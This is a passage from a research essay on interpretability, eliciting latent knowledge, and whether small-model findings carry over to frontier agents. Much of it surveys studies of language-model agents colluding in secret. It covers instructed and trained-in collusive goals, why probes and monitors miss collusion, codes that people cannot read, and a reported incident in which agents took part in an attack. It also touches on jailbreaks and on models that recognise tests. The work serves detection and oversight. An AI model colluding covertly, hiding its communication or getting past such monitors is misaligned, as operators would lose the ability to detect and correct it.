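Hidden facts are a further difficulty. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. But the goals in this version still refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. A vault system rewarded for what the camera shows is closer to this second case, so the theorem doesn't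 guarantee that the system knows whether the diamond is still there.

### Goals, unfamiliar concepts and prediction

Knowing an agent's world model helps researchers infer its goals but doesn't reveal them on its own, since a thief and a guard can have the same map of a vault and want different things. Richens and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of its environment, although behaviour in a single environment doesn't fully determine the goal.

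ELK partly avoids this problem, because people can reject a plan that would lose the diamond without knowing why the system proposed it. But they have to ask about the plan before the system carries it out, and the system has to choose its actions using the predictions they ask about. The vault system works this way by design. If an agent's actions don't depend on its world model, honest answers about its predictions won't reveal what it will do.

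A capable system may also use concepts that people lack. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack that corrupts a computer's memory through a physical effect unknown to science. People can ask whether the camera is showing what is really in the room without understanding the effect, but they can't label examples of such attacks to train the reporter. Christiano and colleagues worry most about systems whose internal concepts don't correspond neatly to human ones at any level of detail. The unexplained features in Walrus might be a mild example.

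*The limited upside of interpretability* objects more generally that advanced AI systems will probably be computationally irreducible, meaning that nothing can predict their behaviour faster than running them. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position far into the future without simulating every moment in between, but ecologists can't do the same for an invasive species. It concludes that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent's behaviour in an environment is to run it there, though simplified models may still reliably predict a limited range of things.

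One reader replied in the comments that safety may need only limited predictions. Nobody can predict each move of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. ELK also requires less than the essay assumes. The network does the difficult computation when it predicts the tank's gauge readings, so the reporter only needs to translate the result. Irreducibility is a good reason to doubt that researchers could inspect an agent once and know how it will behave everywhere, but it is a weaker objection to reading the agent's predictions each time it proposes an action.

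### Giving the agent a separate simulator

Developers could avoid some of these problems by giving an agent a simulator that people already understand. To predict how an object will fall, the agent would send the object's position, speed and shape to a physics engine such as MuJoCo and receive the result. People could read both the query and the result without interpreting any activations.

The agent would still need a learned component to convert camera images into the simulator's terms and correct the simulator's errors. If the simulator predicts that a dropped object will bounce and it splatters instead, this component has to learn the difference. The more it corrects, the more of the agent's actual world model it contains, and people can't read it. The agent might also learn its own physics and ignore the simulator. One proposed safeguard is to give the agent information about the world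 only through the simulator, but then the agent can't perceive anything the simulator leaves out.

That is a serious limitation for frontier agents, whose work involves people, companies and software as well as physical objects. Richens and colleagues think it reasonable to expect agents' abilities to outpace our ability to model complex environments. A separate simulator therefore looks most useful for robots and industrial equipment, where engineers already have good models.

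### Testing reporters where people would be wrong

Physical simulators can also test whether reporters become human simulators. The experiment withholds the labels that people couldn't provide, then uses them to score the result. For the tank, it would work like this:

1. Train a network to predict gauge readings, including many from when the gauge is stuck.
2. Train a probe to read the pressure, using only recordings below 5 and the labels that people would give.
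3. Test the probe on pressures above 5, where the simulator's record gives the correct answer.
4. Train a second probe on correct labels for the high pressures, and test it on new recordings.

When the pressure is 9 but the gauge shows 5, the first probe is translating if it outputs 9 and imitating the gauge if it outputs 5. The second probe checks whether the model contains the true pressure in a form a probe can read. If the second probe fails too, the first probe's failure is little evidence about whether it learned to imitate people.

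Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment on language models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained 96 models to answer correctly when the question contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In one of the 12 data sets, models given "Bob" accepted sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 31 + 45 = 86.

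They trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions, then tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured how much of the gap each probe closed between a poor score and a good one:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

Here $A$ is the probe's AUROC for the correct answers to Bob's hard questions. The floor, 0.53, came from probes trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling, 0.87, came from probes trained on correct labels for Alice's questions. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. On individual data sets, it recovered between 40% and 92%, excluding two data sets where the floor and ceiling were too close to compare.

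The probes therefore mostly tracked the model's knowledge rather than its answers. Probes on middle layers did this more reliably than probes on later layers, which sometimes reproduced the model's wrong answer. This fits Christiano and colleagues' suggestion that a reporter should not depend too much on the network's final output.

Still, an AUROC of 0.79 is too low for a reliable alarm, and the test was easy in some respects. The models had probably learned most of the relevant facts before Mallen and colleagues taught them to give wrong answers, and the questions used ordinary human concepts. Nobody chose Bob's mistakes to fool the probes, whereas a planner that searches for plans with good reports may find cases where the reporter is wrong.

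Later work on hidden knowledge in language models has had mixed results for interpretability. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. Interpretability methods could find the word, but so could methods that used only the model's text. A broader test by an overlapping team, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), used models that acted on a fact but denied knowing it. The most effective techniques wrote the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue, without using its activations. *MechELK* (2026), which combines sparse autoencoders, probes and steering, reports identifying hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive.

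Other researchers train a second network to interpret activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes two such methods, LatentQA and Activation Oracles. These methods are more flexible than linear probes but also have more capacity to learn what a person would say, so they especially need testing on withheld labels.

A physical simulator would allow stricter tests than the quirky models did. Researchers could vary how much the test cases differ from the labelled ones, or make the outcome depend on a force that the labellers don't know about. They could also have a planner search for actions that look safe to the reporter, then use the simulator to check whether they are. In the tank, this would mean searching for heating schedules where the reported pressure is low but the actual pressure is high.

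However, a network trained only on fluids doesn't need to represent what people believe. With the tank, imitating people is easy because the human answer is the gauge reading, but in a more complicated system the network might have nothing from which to construct that answer. A reporter could then pass because imitating people was too difficult. Imitation is a more realistic danger with language models, which have learned a great deal about people's beliefs from text. A fair physical test would therefore include a simulated observer who sees only part of the system and draws conclusions from it, and would train the network to predict both the physics and the observer's conclusions.

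## What model internals reveal about groups of interacting agents

Reading one agent's world model won't reveal everything that happens when several agents act together. Each agent might look harmless on its own while the group does something its operator never approved. Researchers have studied the internals of small policies (the networks that choose agents' actions) trained together in a game, and of language models that talk to each other.

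### Small policies trained together

Poupart and colleagues argue that researchers should apply standard interpretability tools to multi-agent systems after training. These tools don't require changing the agents' design. The main alternative is to build agents from parts that people can read, such as decision trees, but Poupart and colleagues think such designs are too rigid for large systems and often reduce performance.

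They suggest comparing agents' activations to see which agents have taken on similar roles. Steering could divide goals among agents, for example by having them take turns at different resource sites. If the agents have invented their own messages, researchers could look for messages that correspond to similar activations in different agents. Tracing what influenced a decision could show how much each agent contributed to a success. The usual way to measure contribution, Shapley values, compares how well the team does with and without each agent in every possible combination. Ten agents have 1,024 combinations, and each added agent doubles that number, so an exact answer soon requires a lot of computation.

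Poupart and colleagues report no experiments and acknowledge that no ground-truth explanations exist to check the results against. But a game engine records what every agent is doing, so researchers can test what each agent represents about the others.

An early test of this kind used capture the flag, a video game in which two teams try to take each other's flags. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 30 agents that saw only the screen and the score and couldn't send each other messages. The researchers used the game engine to answer 200 yes/no questions about each moment of play, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?", and trained probes to read the answers from an agent's activations. The probe for whether both flags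 were lying away from their bases had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for an agent that had trained by playing against itself.

After 45,000 games, information about whether an agent's teammate was holding the flag was spread over many activations. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron was active only when the teammate was holding it. The agents learned about the bases and picking up the flag before they learned about their teammates' situation.

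These findings don't show that an agent acts on what it represents, or that two teammates share a plan. During training, the agents developed a habit of following a teammate who had the flag and later lost that habit, so agents can behave differently even when they have the same knowledge.

### Signals sent and signals used

A pattern in the messages that agents send is not enough to show that they are communicating, because the other agents may ignore the messages. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, in which the messages change what another agent does. Most of the measures in use at the time detected only signalling.

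Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent picks an action and a table gives the reward for each combination. The agents could also send each other messages. In some cases an agent's messages predicted its own next action but had no effect on its partner. The researchers attribute such messages to the task and the network's design. For example, if the same layers produce both the message and the action, the message could carry information about the action even though sending it earns no reward.

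One common measure of signalling is speaker consistency:

$$SC = \sum_{a,m} p(a,m)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

Here $p(a,m)$ is how often the sender sends message $m$ and then takes action $a$, so the formula doesn't include the receiver. The score is 1 bit if the sender always sends 0 before going left and 1 before going right, and goes each way half the time, and it is 0 if the sender's messages are unrelated to its actions.

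Replacing the sender's action with the receiver's is an obvious fix, but it can miss listening that depends on the situation. In an invented example with two games, the sender truthfully announces "left" or "right". The receiver does best by copying the sender in the first game and by doing the opposite in the second.

| Receiver | First game, "left" | First game, "right" | Second game, "left" | Second game, "right" |
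|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores messages | left | left | right | right |
| Uses messages | left | right | right | left |

If we pool the two games, both receivers go left half the time after either message, so the repaired measure gives 0 for both. Lowe and colleagues instead propose a measure called the causal influence of communication. They hold the game and the receiver's observation fixed, substitute each possible message, and record how the receiver's action probabilities change. They calculate a score from these changes within each game, then average over games. The first receiver scores 0 and the second scores 1 bit.

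This test intervenes on messages the way steering and ablation intervene on activations. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes high causal influence as necessary and sufficient for listening.

In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), a receiver with a learned world model passed the test with a causal influence score of 1.0. It also had a decoder that turned its internal state into a picture. Decoding that state after different messages showed what each message led the receiver to represent, such as the end of a left-hand corridor. This comes close to translating an invented language, but it requires a decoder, which most agents don't have.

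### Secret collusion and one score per agent

Language-model agents usually write to each other in ordinary language, so people can read their messages. The worry is secret collusion, in which agents work together towards an outcome their operator hasn't approved and hide that they are doing so. Each message might look innocent by itself. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents sharing an unsanctioned message board took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

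*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a benchmark that tests whether agents' activations reveal collusion that their conversation doesn't. In its main task, a committee of four language-model agents discusses a case and votes for one of two options. In half of the 100 runs, two of the agents have private instructions to push the worse option without being noticed, and a private channel for planning. The 50 scenarios cover 17 fields, including medicine, finance and law.

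Rose and colleagues first train a linear probe to separate colluders' activations from honest agents' activations. This gives one score per agent, which is higher if the agent looks more like a colluder. They then combine the scores into one number for the group. If $s_{[1]}$ is the highest score and $s_{[4]}$ the lowest, two of their five methods are

$$S_{\text{peak}} = s_{[1]}$$

$$S_{\text{split}} = \frac{s_{[1]} + s_{[2]}}{2} - \frac{s_{[3]} + s_{[4]}}{2}$$

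The first looks for one very suspicious agent, and the second looks for a suspicious pair. These invented scores show how they can disagree.

| Group | Agents' scores | Peak | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two colluders | 2.0, 2.0, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Three colluders | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Honest, with one unusual agent | 2.4, 0, 0, 0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Honest, with a topic that raises every score | 2.3, 2.2, 2.1, 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

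The peak method ranks both honest groups as more suspicious than the colluding ones. The split method works well on the pair of colluders, but it ranks the three colluders as less suspicious than the honest group with one unusual agent.

The other three methods use more information. One combines several summaries of the scores, such as their range and variance. Another gives a classifier the four agents' activations, sorted by score. The third ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are.

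If we knew exactly how the scores were distributed with and without collusion, the best test would be to compare how probable the observed scores are in each case. But we don't know which agents are colluding. Four agents can form 11 groups of two or more, and eight agents can form 247. The best test for one group may be poor for another, and it also depends on how much collusion raises the scores. Rose and colleagues know of no single test that is best across all these possibilities, and they think there probably isn't one. The best test also depends on how collusion is spread over time. If collusion is rare but produces very high scores, it is better to look at the highest score so far. If it is constant but raises them only slightly, it is better to add the scores up.

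### Good results on a new task, weaker ones on uninstructed collusion

The researchers trained their probes only on the committee runs, then tested them on new tasks. One was a blackjack game in which two players secretly share information. For each of four language models, the best of the five methods had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on this game. A Claude model that read the conversations, and had seen examples from the probes' training data, caught only 11 of the 20 colluding runs.

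That result is impressive, but the test had only 40 runs per model. The best method also differed between models and tasks, and someone deploying a monitor has to choose a method before seeing the results. The probes did worse on a more varied set of tasks that included code review and news writing. On one model, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Since the set contained at most 36 honest runs, a single false alarm would have exceeded that rate, so the 38% is the share caught with no false alarms and only a very rough estimate of performance at 1%.

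In all these tests, somebody had told the agents to collude, but Rose and colleagues also used a set-up in which nobody did. Two agents have to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault stops them from sending enough information to check it properly. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent counted as colluding. The five methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.73, and three of them were no better than chance. Reading the agents' explanations would not have helped much either, since they mentioned coordination in only 2 of those 229 rounds.

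The low scores may partly reflect doubtful labels. Rose and colleagues can't tell whether the agents colluded deliberately or judged the work badly, and a collusion probe shouldn't flag bad judgement.

### Told to collude, or choosing to?

Probes may score highly on instructed collusion because they detect the instruction to collude rather than the collusion itself. A language model's activations depend on all the text in its context, including its private instructions. In NARCBench, every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, so a probe could separate them perfectly by detecting the instruction alone.

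To test this, Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, reused the 50 committee scenarios and added "decliners", agents who receive the same instruction but refuse it, along with a note saying that they have decided not to take part. They trained a probe on their data with the NARCBench recipe, and its AUROC for separating colluders from decliners was 0.46, about the same as guessing. They also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of decliners and 19% of agents who had no extra instruction.

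The timing of the test also matters. Rose and colleagues scored their committee runs after the vote, when the outcome is already visible. Mohsin and Rahman found that a rule with no access to activations, "flag the group if anyone voted for the colluders' option", has an AUROC of 0.99 at that point but detects nothing before the vote. They therefore scored groups before the vote and counted every attempt, including those that failed.

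The researchers then retrained the probe with decliners among its honest examples, and it separated colluders from decliners perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But the decliners' activations also reflected their note, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting an instruction without a note. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages, and reran the model on the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In three repetitions, one on a code-review task and two with other language models, it fell from about 1.00 to between 0.75 and 0.80.

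The instruction therefore seems to account for most of the probe's success. Removing text also gives the probe inputs unlike any it was trained on, which could explain some of the fall. Another comparison avoids this problem by looking at groups whose colluders never acted on their instruction, meaning they made no private deal and didn't vote for the target. The probe still flagged 59% of these groups, compared with 90% of the groups whose colluders did act and 5% of the groups with decliners.

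Mohsin and Rahman then looked for the decision to collude. They gave all the agents the collusion instruction and told them they could choose whether to follow it, so a probe trained to separate those who joined from those who refused couldn't use the instruction. With the instruction removed, this probe separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 0.73, better than the retrained probe's 0.61. The activations apparently contain some information about the decision. However, the best version of the probe for monitoring whole groups caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, even with the instruction present. Its worst false alarms came from agents coordinating honestly in private, and training on more examples of agents who joined did not help.

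### A goal trained into the weights

An agent could also pick up a collusive goal during training, with no instruction for a probe to detect. Mohsin and Rahman imitated this by fine-tuning one copy of the model on colluders' replies, after removing the instruction to collude, and a second copy on the replies of honest agents who had coordinated. In a pilot, agents running the first copy voted for the target option 96% of the time, while agents running the second copy or the original model never did.

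The retrained probe separated the first copy's agents from the second copy's with an AUROC of 0.995, although no prompt mentioned collusion. It had been trained only on instructed agents, so it must detect something more than the presence of an instruction. It also scored 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target.

However, the probe's alarm threshold was badly calibrated for this test. It had given 1% false alarms in the earlier tests, but here it flagged 21% of groups with the honest copy and 28% of groups with the original model, along with every group with the collusive copy. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive groups. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the first probe may have detected something other than the goal, such as a way of arguing that the collusive copy learned from the colluders'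 replies.

An ablation gives some evidence that the model uses the direction the retrained probe found. When Mohsin and Rahman erased that direction from colluders' activations, the share of successful attempts fell from 41% to 26%. When they erased a random direction instead, the share was 43%. Adding the probe's direction to decliners' activations did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the direction represents an active goal that the agent hasn't refused, which would explain why the probe flags agents that have the instruction but haven't acted on it.

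### What these alarms would be worth

If a company ran 1,000 honest episodes and 10 in which agents colluded, the free-choice probe would raise 10 false alarms at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With a recall of 45%, it would catch four or five of the 10 colluding episodes. The table compares these results with those for a stricter threshold and for the retrained probe on agents whose goal is in their weights.

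| Probe | Colluding episodes caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice, 1% false alarms | 4.5 of 10 | 10 | 31% |
| Free choice, 0.1% false alarms | 2.4 of 10 | 1 | 71% |
| Retrained, goal in the weights, old threshold | 10 of 10 | 210–280 | 3–5% |

The bottom row shows that a probe with an AUROC of 0.995 can still perform poorly in a new setting if nobody resets the threshold. Mohsin and Rahman point out that resetting it requires only honest episodes from the new setting, which are easy to collect. Rare collusion is a harder problem, because with 100,000 honest episodes for every 10 colluding ones, even the first probe would raise 1,000 false alarms while catching four or five cases.

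A weak alarm may still be worth having, because the agents' public conversation often shows little sign of collusion. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given the option each agent had supported in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. The retrained probe caught 86%, mostly because it could detect an instruction that didn't appear in the public conversation. That would be useful if an attacker had given an agent the instruction without the operator's knowledge, but much less useful if the operator could read the agents' prompts or if the agents had started to collude on their own.

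A text classifier can also outperform a probe. Other researchers had released episodes in which agents colluded without being instructed to and discussed their collusion openly. On these episodes, the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.50, while a classifier that only counted words had 0.89.

### Codes formed by joint training

The committee agents wrote in ordinary English, but Pierucci and colleagues argue that agents may stop doing so if developers train them together to cooperate. Joint training rewards messages that help the partner act well, whether or not a person can understand them.

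They describe two pressures. The first is compression. If messages are limited or penalized, agents do better by sending only the distinctions their partners need. For example, one of two warehouse robots might see the aisles and send the other a single 0 or 1. The best rule might be to send 1 if the left aisle is blocked, or if the right aisle is clear and the battery is low. The other robot can use the message to decide which way to turn, but no ordinary word covers exactly the cases in which the message is 1. The second pressure is that the agents' internal representations adapt to the messages. If a code groups situations in a certain way, both agents do better by representing them that way, so their activations may also become harder for people to interpret.

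The evidence comes from small experiments that Pierucci and colleagues review. Kottur and colleagues found that agents could reach near-perfect performance with codes that people could hardly interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela took agents that had learned a human language and trained them to succeed at a task that didn't depend on language. The agents' messages drifted away from ordinary usage but remained useful to them. Ohmer and colleagues found that agents came to represent more strongly the attributes that their code distinguished, and that partners' representations became more alike.

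This makes drift plausible for jointly trained language models, but Pierucci and colleagues present no experiment on such models. Lee and colleagues also found that extra constraints on grammar and meaning could limit the drift, so developers may be able to prevent it. Having to work with people as well as with each other would also push agents to remain understandable. If a code did form, researchers could still test its effects without translating it, by substituting one message for another and measuring how the receiver's behaviour changed.

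### What the small simulations contributed

Research on the games drew an important distinction that research on collusion has yet to adopt. Rose and colleagues would ideally count agents as colluding only if removing some of their communication would stop the harmful action, which is very close to the test for positive listening. But they can't always rerun an episode with a message missing, so their working definition requires only that the agents communicated and then took the harmful action. They say they could run the causal test on their committee task and plan to do so.

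Mohsin and Rahman's results suggest that it is worth running. Every instructed agent voted for the target in 41% of the episodes with collusion instructions, and in 43% of the episodes where the instructed agents had no private channel and believed they were acting alone. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of episodes differ in number and may differ in other ways. But if the private messages made little difference to the votes, much of what these benchmarks measure as collusion is several agents separately following the same instruction.

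Small simulations also provide nearly all the evidence that training agents together produces codes people can't read. Language models would be poorly suited to studying how a code forms from nothing, since they have already been trained on human language.

The detectors draw much less on the game studies. Rose and colleagues took their probes from work on deception in single language models and their group scores from statistics. Mohsin and Rahman likewise based their controls on earlier tests of language models, and cite neither the capture-the-flag study nor the work on signalling and listening. Their most informative comparison, between agents that accepted an instruction and agents that refused it, could not be run on capture-the-flag agents, which receive no instructions.

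## Whether findings on small models carry over to frontier agents

The second step of the investment case requires something learned from a small model to hold for a frontier agent. This could be a method, such as a way of reading activations; a mechanism, meaning that both networks solve a problem in the same way; or a lesson about evaluation, such as a control that exposes a misleading result. One can carry over without the others. For instance, a probe might work equally well on two networks that plan in different ways.

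### Methods: sparse autoencoders on language models

On chess and Othello, SAEs recovered far more from trained networks than from random ones, but linear probes did much better than SAEs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar comparison on a safety task, trying to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters.

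The training set had about 4,000 requests. Some of the harmful ones included a jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The main test took requests from different sources and used different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

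Linear probes on the raw activations outperformed SAE probes on this test and were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The team had expected SAEs to have an advantage, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and a probe using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

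Smith and colleagues cite poor results from other groups that used SAEs to steer a model or make it forget dangerous knowledge. SAEs were more useful for discovery. With them, the team found that the harmful and harmless training requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and removed these differences before training the final probes. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs at spotting such flaws in a data set.

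Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the harmful-intent test provides little evidence about whether SAE features are correct. Even a perfect dictionary might not give better probes, because harmful intent may depend on many concepts at once. Marks sees more value in SAEs where nobody has data that isolates the unwanted process. His example is a classifier of people's biographies that had learned to rely on gender. Researchers switched off the gender-related features without needing examples labelled by gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the example doesn't show that SAEs were needed here, though it does show what they might do on a harder problem.

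Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had steered language models poorly. In its task, a model has to follow an ordinary instruction while steering pushes its answer towards a concept such as baseball. They suspected that the SAE features had bad labels, so they relabelled them, using a version of the F1 score to compare when each feature was active with the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. With the new labels, SAE steering worked almost as well as LoRA, a common form of light fine-tuning, though asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better.

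This is good evidence that some SAE features control what their labels describe. But the researchers kept at most the 50 best matches between features and tags, and tuned the steering strength for each one, so the result provides little evidence about a typical feature. The method also required labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

In the other, less encouraging result, Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on language models: 0.87 versus 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 versus 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing specific facts. These benchmarks therefore can't confirm that an SAE has found the features the model uses. Scoring partly random SAEs on the chess network would show whether a test with known answers can distinguish them from fully trained ones.

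The board-game results therefore correctly predicted that linear probes would outperform SAEs. But the probes had the advantage of labels in both cases, so one could have guessed this without the board games. Advance evidence of the weakness on new kinds of request would have been more valuable, but the board-game scores couldn't reveal it because they came from the same kinds of games that the SAEs had trained on.

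### Mechanisms: planning a route and planning a rhyme

Researchers often use rhyming couplets to look in language models for something comparable to the Sokoban agent's plan. The second line has to rhyme with the first, so it helps to choose its last word early.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a next line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). So the features affected a word the model had not yet written.

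*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a model plans only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write suitable words before it (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" early, but it would write "is" whatever the answer was, so this would not be backward planning.

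Researchers tested versions of the language model Qwen-3 with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. They found features for words like "accountant" that were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, while multiplying them by five in cases a model had got wrong made "an" much more likely. Boosting random features did not help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all the other features fixed, so the planned word seems to have acted through other features that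 select the article, not just through a direct association between "accountant" and "an".

On rhyming couplets, the same models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom prepared for it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied three families of language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They trained probes on the activations at the line break to predict the second line's last word. The advantage of these probes over probes at the next position tended to grow with model size, and was clear in the largest model of each family.

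They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a prompt that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then ended with the other rhyme up to 63% of the time (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Most of this effect came from five attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. In every other model, including the one with 70 billion parameters, the replacement had almost no effect, and the model kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The estimates come from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between Gemma-3-27B and the largest models of the other two families is large.

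*What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which seems to conflict with these results. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of planning. The paper counts a representation of the rhyme family, for example anything that rhymes with "night", as forward planning, but a model can represent the sound it needs without having chosen a word.

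Some language models and the Sokoban agent both have activations that represent a later output, and editing those activations changes what the network goes on to do. In the "accountant" example, the representation also affects a step before that output.

The rest of the comparison is only an analogy. The Sokoban plan links many moves in order, and the network builds it by extending routes from square to square, selecting among competing routes and pruning dead ends. These operations depend on the board's layout, whereas the evidence from language models concerns a single future word. That evidence doesn't show a model comparing the consequences of several options, which Bush and colleagues require for planning. When Claude switched from "rabbit" to "habit", it may have already compared the two, or it may have found "habit" only once "rabbit" was unavailable.

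Research on games helped language researchers decide what to look for. Ma and Rui cite earlier findings on chess and Othello networks as a reason to ask whether language models plan internally. But nobody could have predicted the five attention heads in Gemma from the path channels in a Sokoban network. Planning a rhyme about eight words ahead is also very different from following a plan for hours, as a frontier agent does.

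### Lessons about evaluation

The rhyme experiments also showed a gap between what a probe can read and what a network uses. Replacing activations in Llama-3.1-70B showed that the model does not plan its rhymes at the line break, though probing alone might have suggested that it does.

Using controls to separate two explanations for a probe's score also carries over. A probe could have scored well by detecting the move number in chess, brackets in the harmful-intent data or the instruction in the collusion benchmark. Each data set needed its own control, but researchers can always ask whether a probe could get the same score without detecting what they care about.

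Lessons like this transfer well because they concern what an experiment can prove with any kind of network, so researchers don't necessarily need simulators to learn them. Ma and Rui, for example, take their warning about overly flexible probes from work on language. Known ground truth is more useful for measuring how badly a flawed evaluation can mislead researchers, as the tests of SAEs on artificial activations did.

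Fear and colleagues steered Walrus, the fluid simulator, with a technique borrowed from language-model research, so this transfer went the opposite way, from language models to a physical model. Its success shows that subtracting one set of average activations from another can produce a useful direction in a network that has never processed text, so the technique doesn't depend on some peculiarity of language. But this doesn't make steering more reliable in frontier agents, or show that a technique developed on fluid models would work on them.

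Language model researchers could learn more from the steering's faults, some of which showed up only in the pressure field. They could check for similar hidden damage in a language model by testing unrelated abilities before and after steering.

### What could break the transfer

Small simulators and game agents differ from frontier agents in several ways, each of which could make a finding fail to carry over.

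| Difference | Small simulators and game agents | Frontier agents | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The Sokoban agent's memory has a place for every square | Transformers store information at positions in a text | A plan may have no fixed or obvious location |
| Training data | One game, or a set of physical simulations | A large share of human writing, then practice on many tasks | Nobody can list all the relevant concepts, and the model also knows what people believe |
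| Scale | Up to about a billion parameters in most cases | Far more | New mechanisms may appear, or old ones may disappear |
| Tool use | The agent's memory is internal | The agent can write notes, run programs and ask other agents | Part of the plan may be outside the activations |
| Awareness of being tested | Training includes nothing about tests | The model has read about AI testing and may recognise a test | Behaviour and activations during a test may differ from those in ordinary use |

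Planning does not simply increase with parameter count. Gemma-3-27B uses a representation at the line break that a Llama model more than twice its size doesn't use. The two families also differ in architecture and training data, and Ma and Rui did not separate their effects.

Tool use could make a frontier agent easier to understand in some respects, because the agent may write its plan in a file that people can read. But it might not write down every plan, and its written plans might not match what it does. A probe developed on an agent whose whole memory is internal might miss a plan that a frontier agent has split between its activations and its notes.

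Small models are probably least useful for studying awareness of being tested. Researchers could reward a game agent for behaving differently when it receives a signal that marks test episodes. This would provide ground truth for checking methods that look for such behaviour. But the agent would respond to a signal the researchers chose, whereas a language model might recognise a test from many subtle clues that nobody has labelled.

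### Small networks as laboratory organisms

Defenders of small-model research compare small networks to the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Biologists can control these animals' environment, repeat experiments and take measurements that would be difficult in people. Similarly, researchers can trace a small network's computation in detail, then ask which of its principles also hold in larger networks. Defenders consider it unreasonable to demand proof that every finding applies to frontier models, since biologists publish results on mice before anyone knows whether they hold for people.

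The analogy with studying mice to learn about people supports doing some of this research, but it has weaknesses. Mice and people share ancestors, so biologists have reason to expect many of the same genes and organs in both. A Sokoban agent and a language model may share only a general training procedure and some building blocks. Small language models resemble frontier models more closely, because they have similar designs and also learn from human text. Even so, several small Qwen models failed on the "an accountant" example, where a larger one succeeded.

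Biologists use animals partly because they can't ethically run the same experiments on people, but that reason doesn't apply to neural networks. Ma and Rui could edit the activations of a model with 70 billion parameters directly. A small network is worth using as a substitute when it has something the large one lacks, such as known correct answers, or when experiments on the large one would be too expensive or its developer doesn't allow access.

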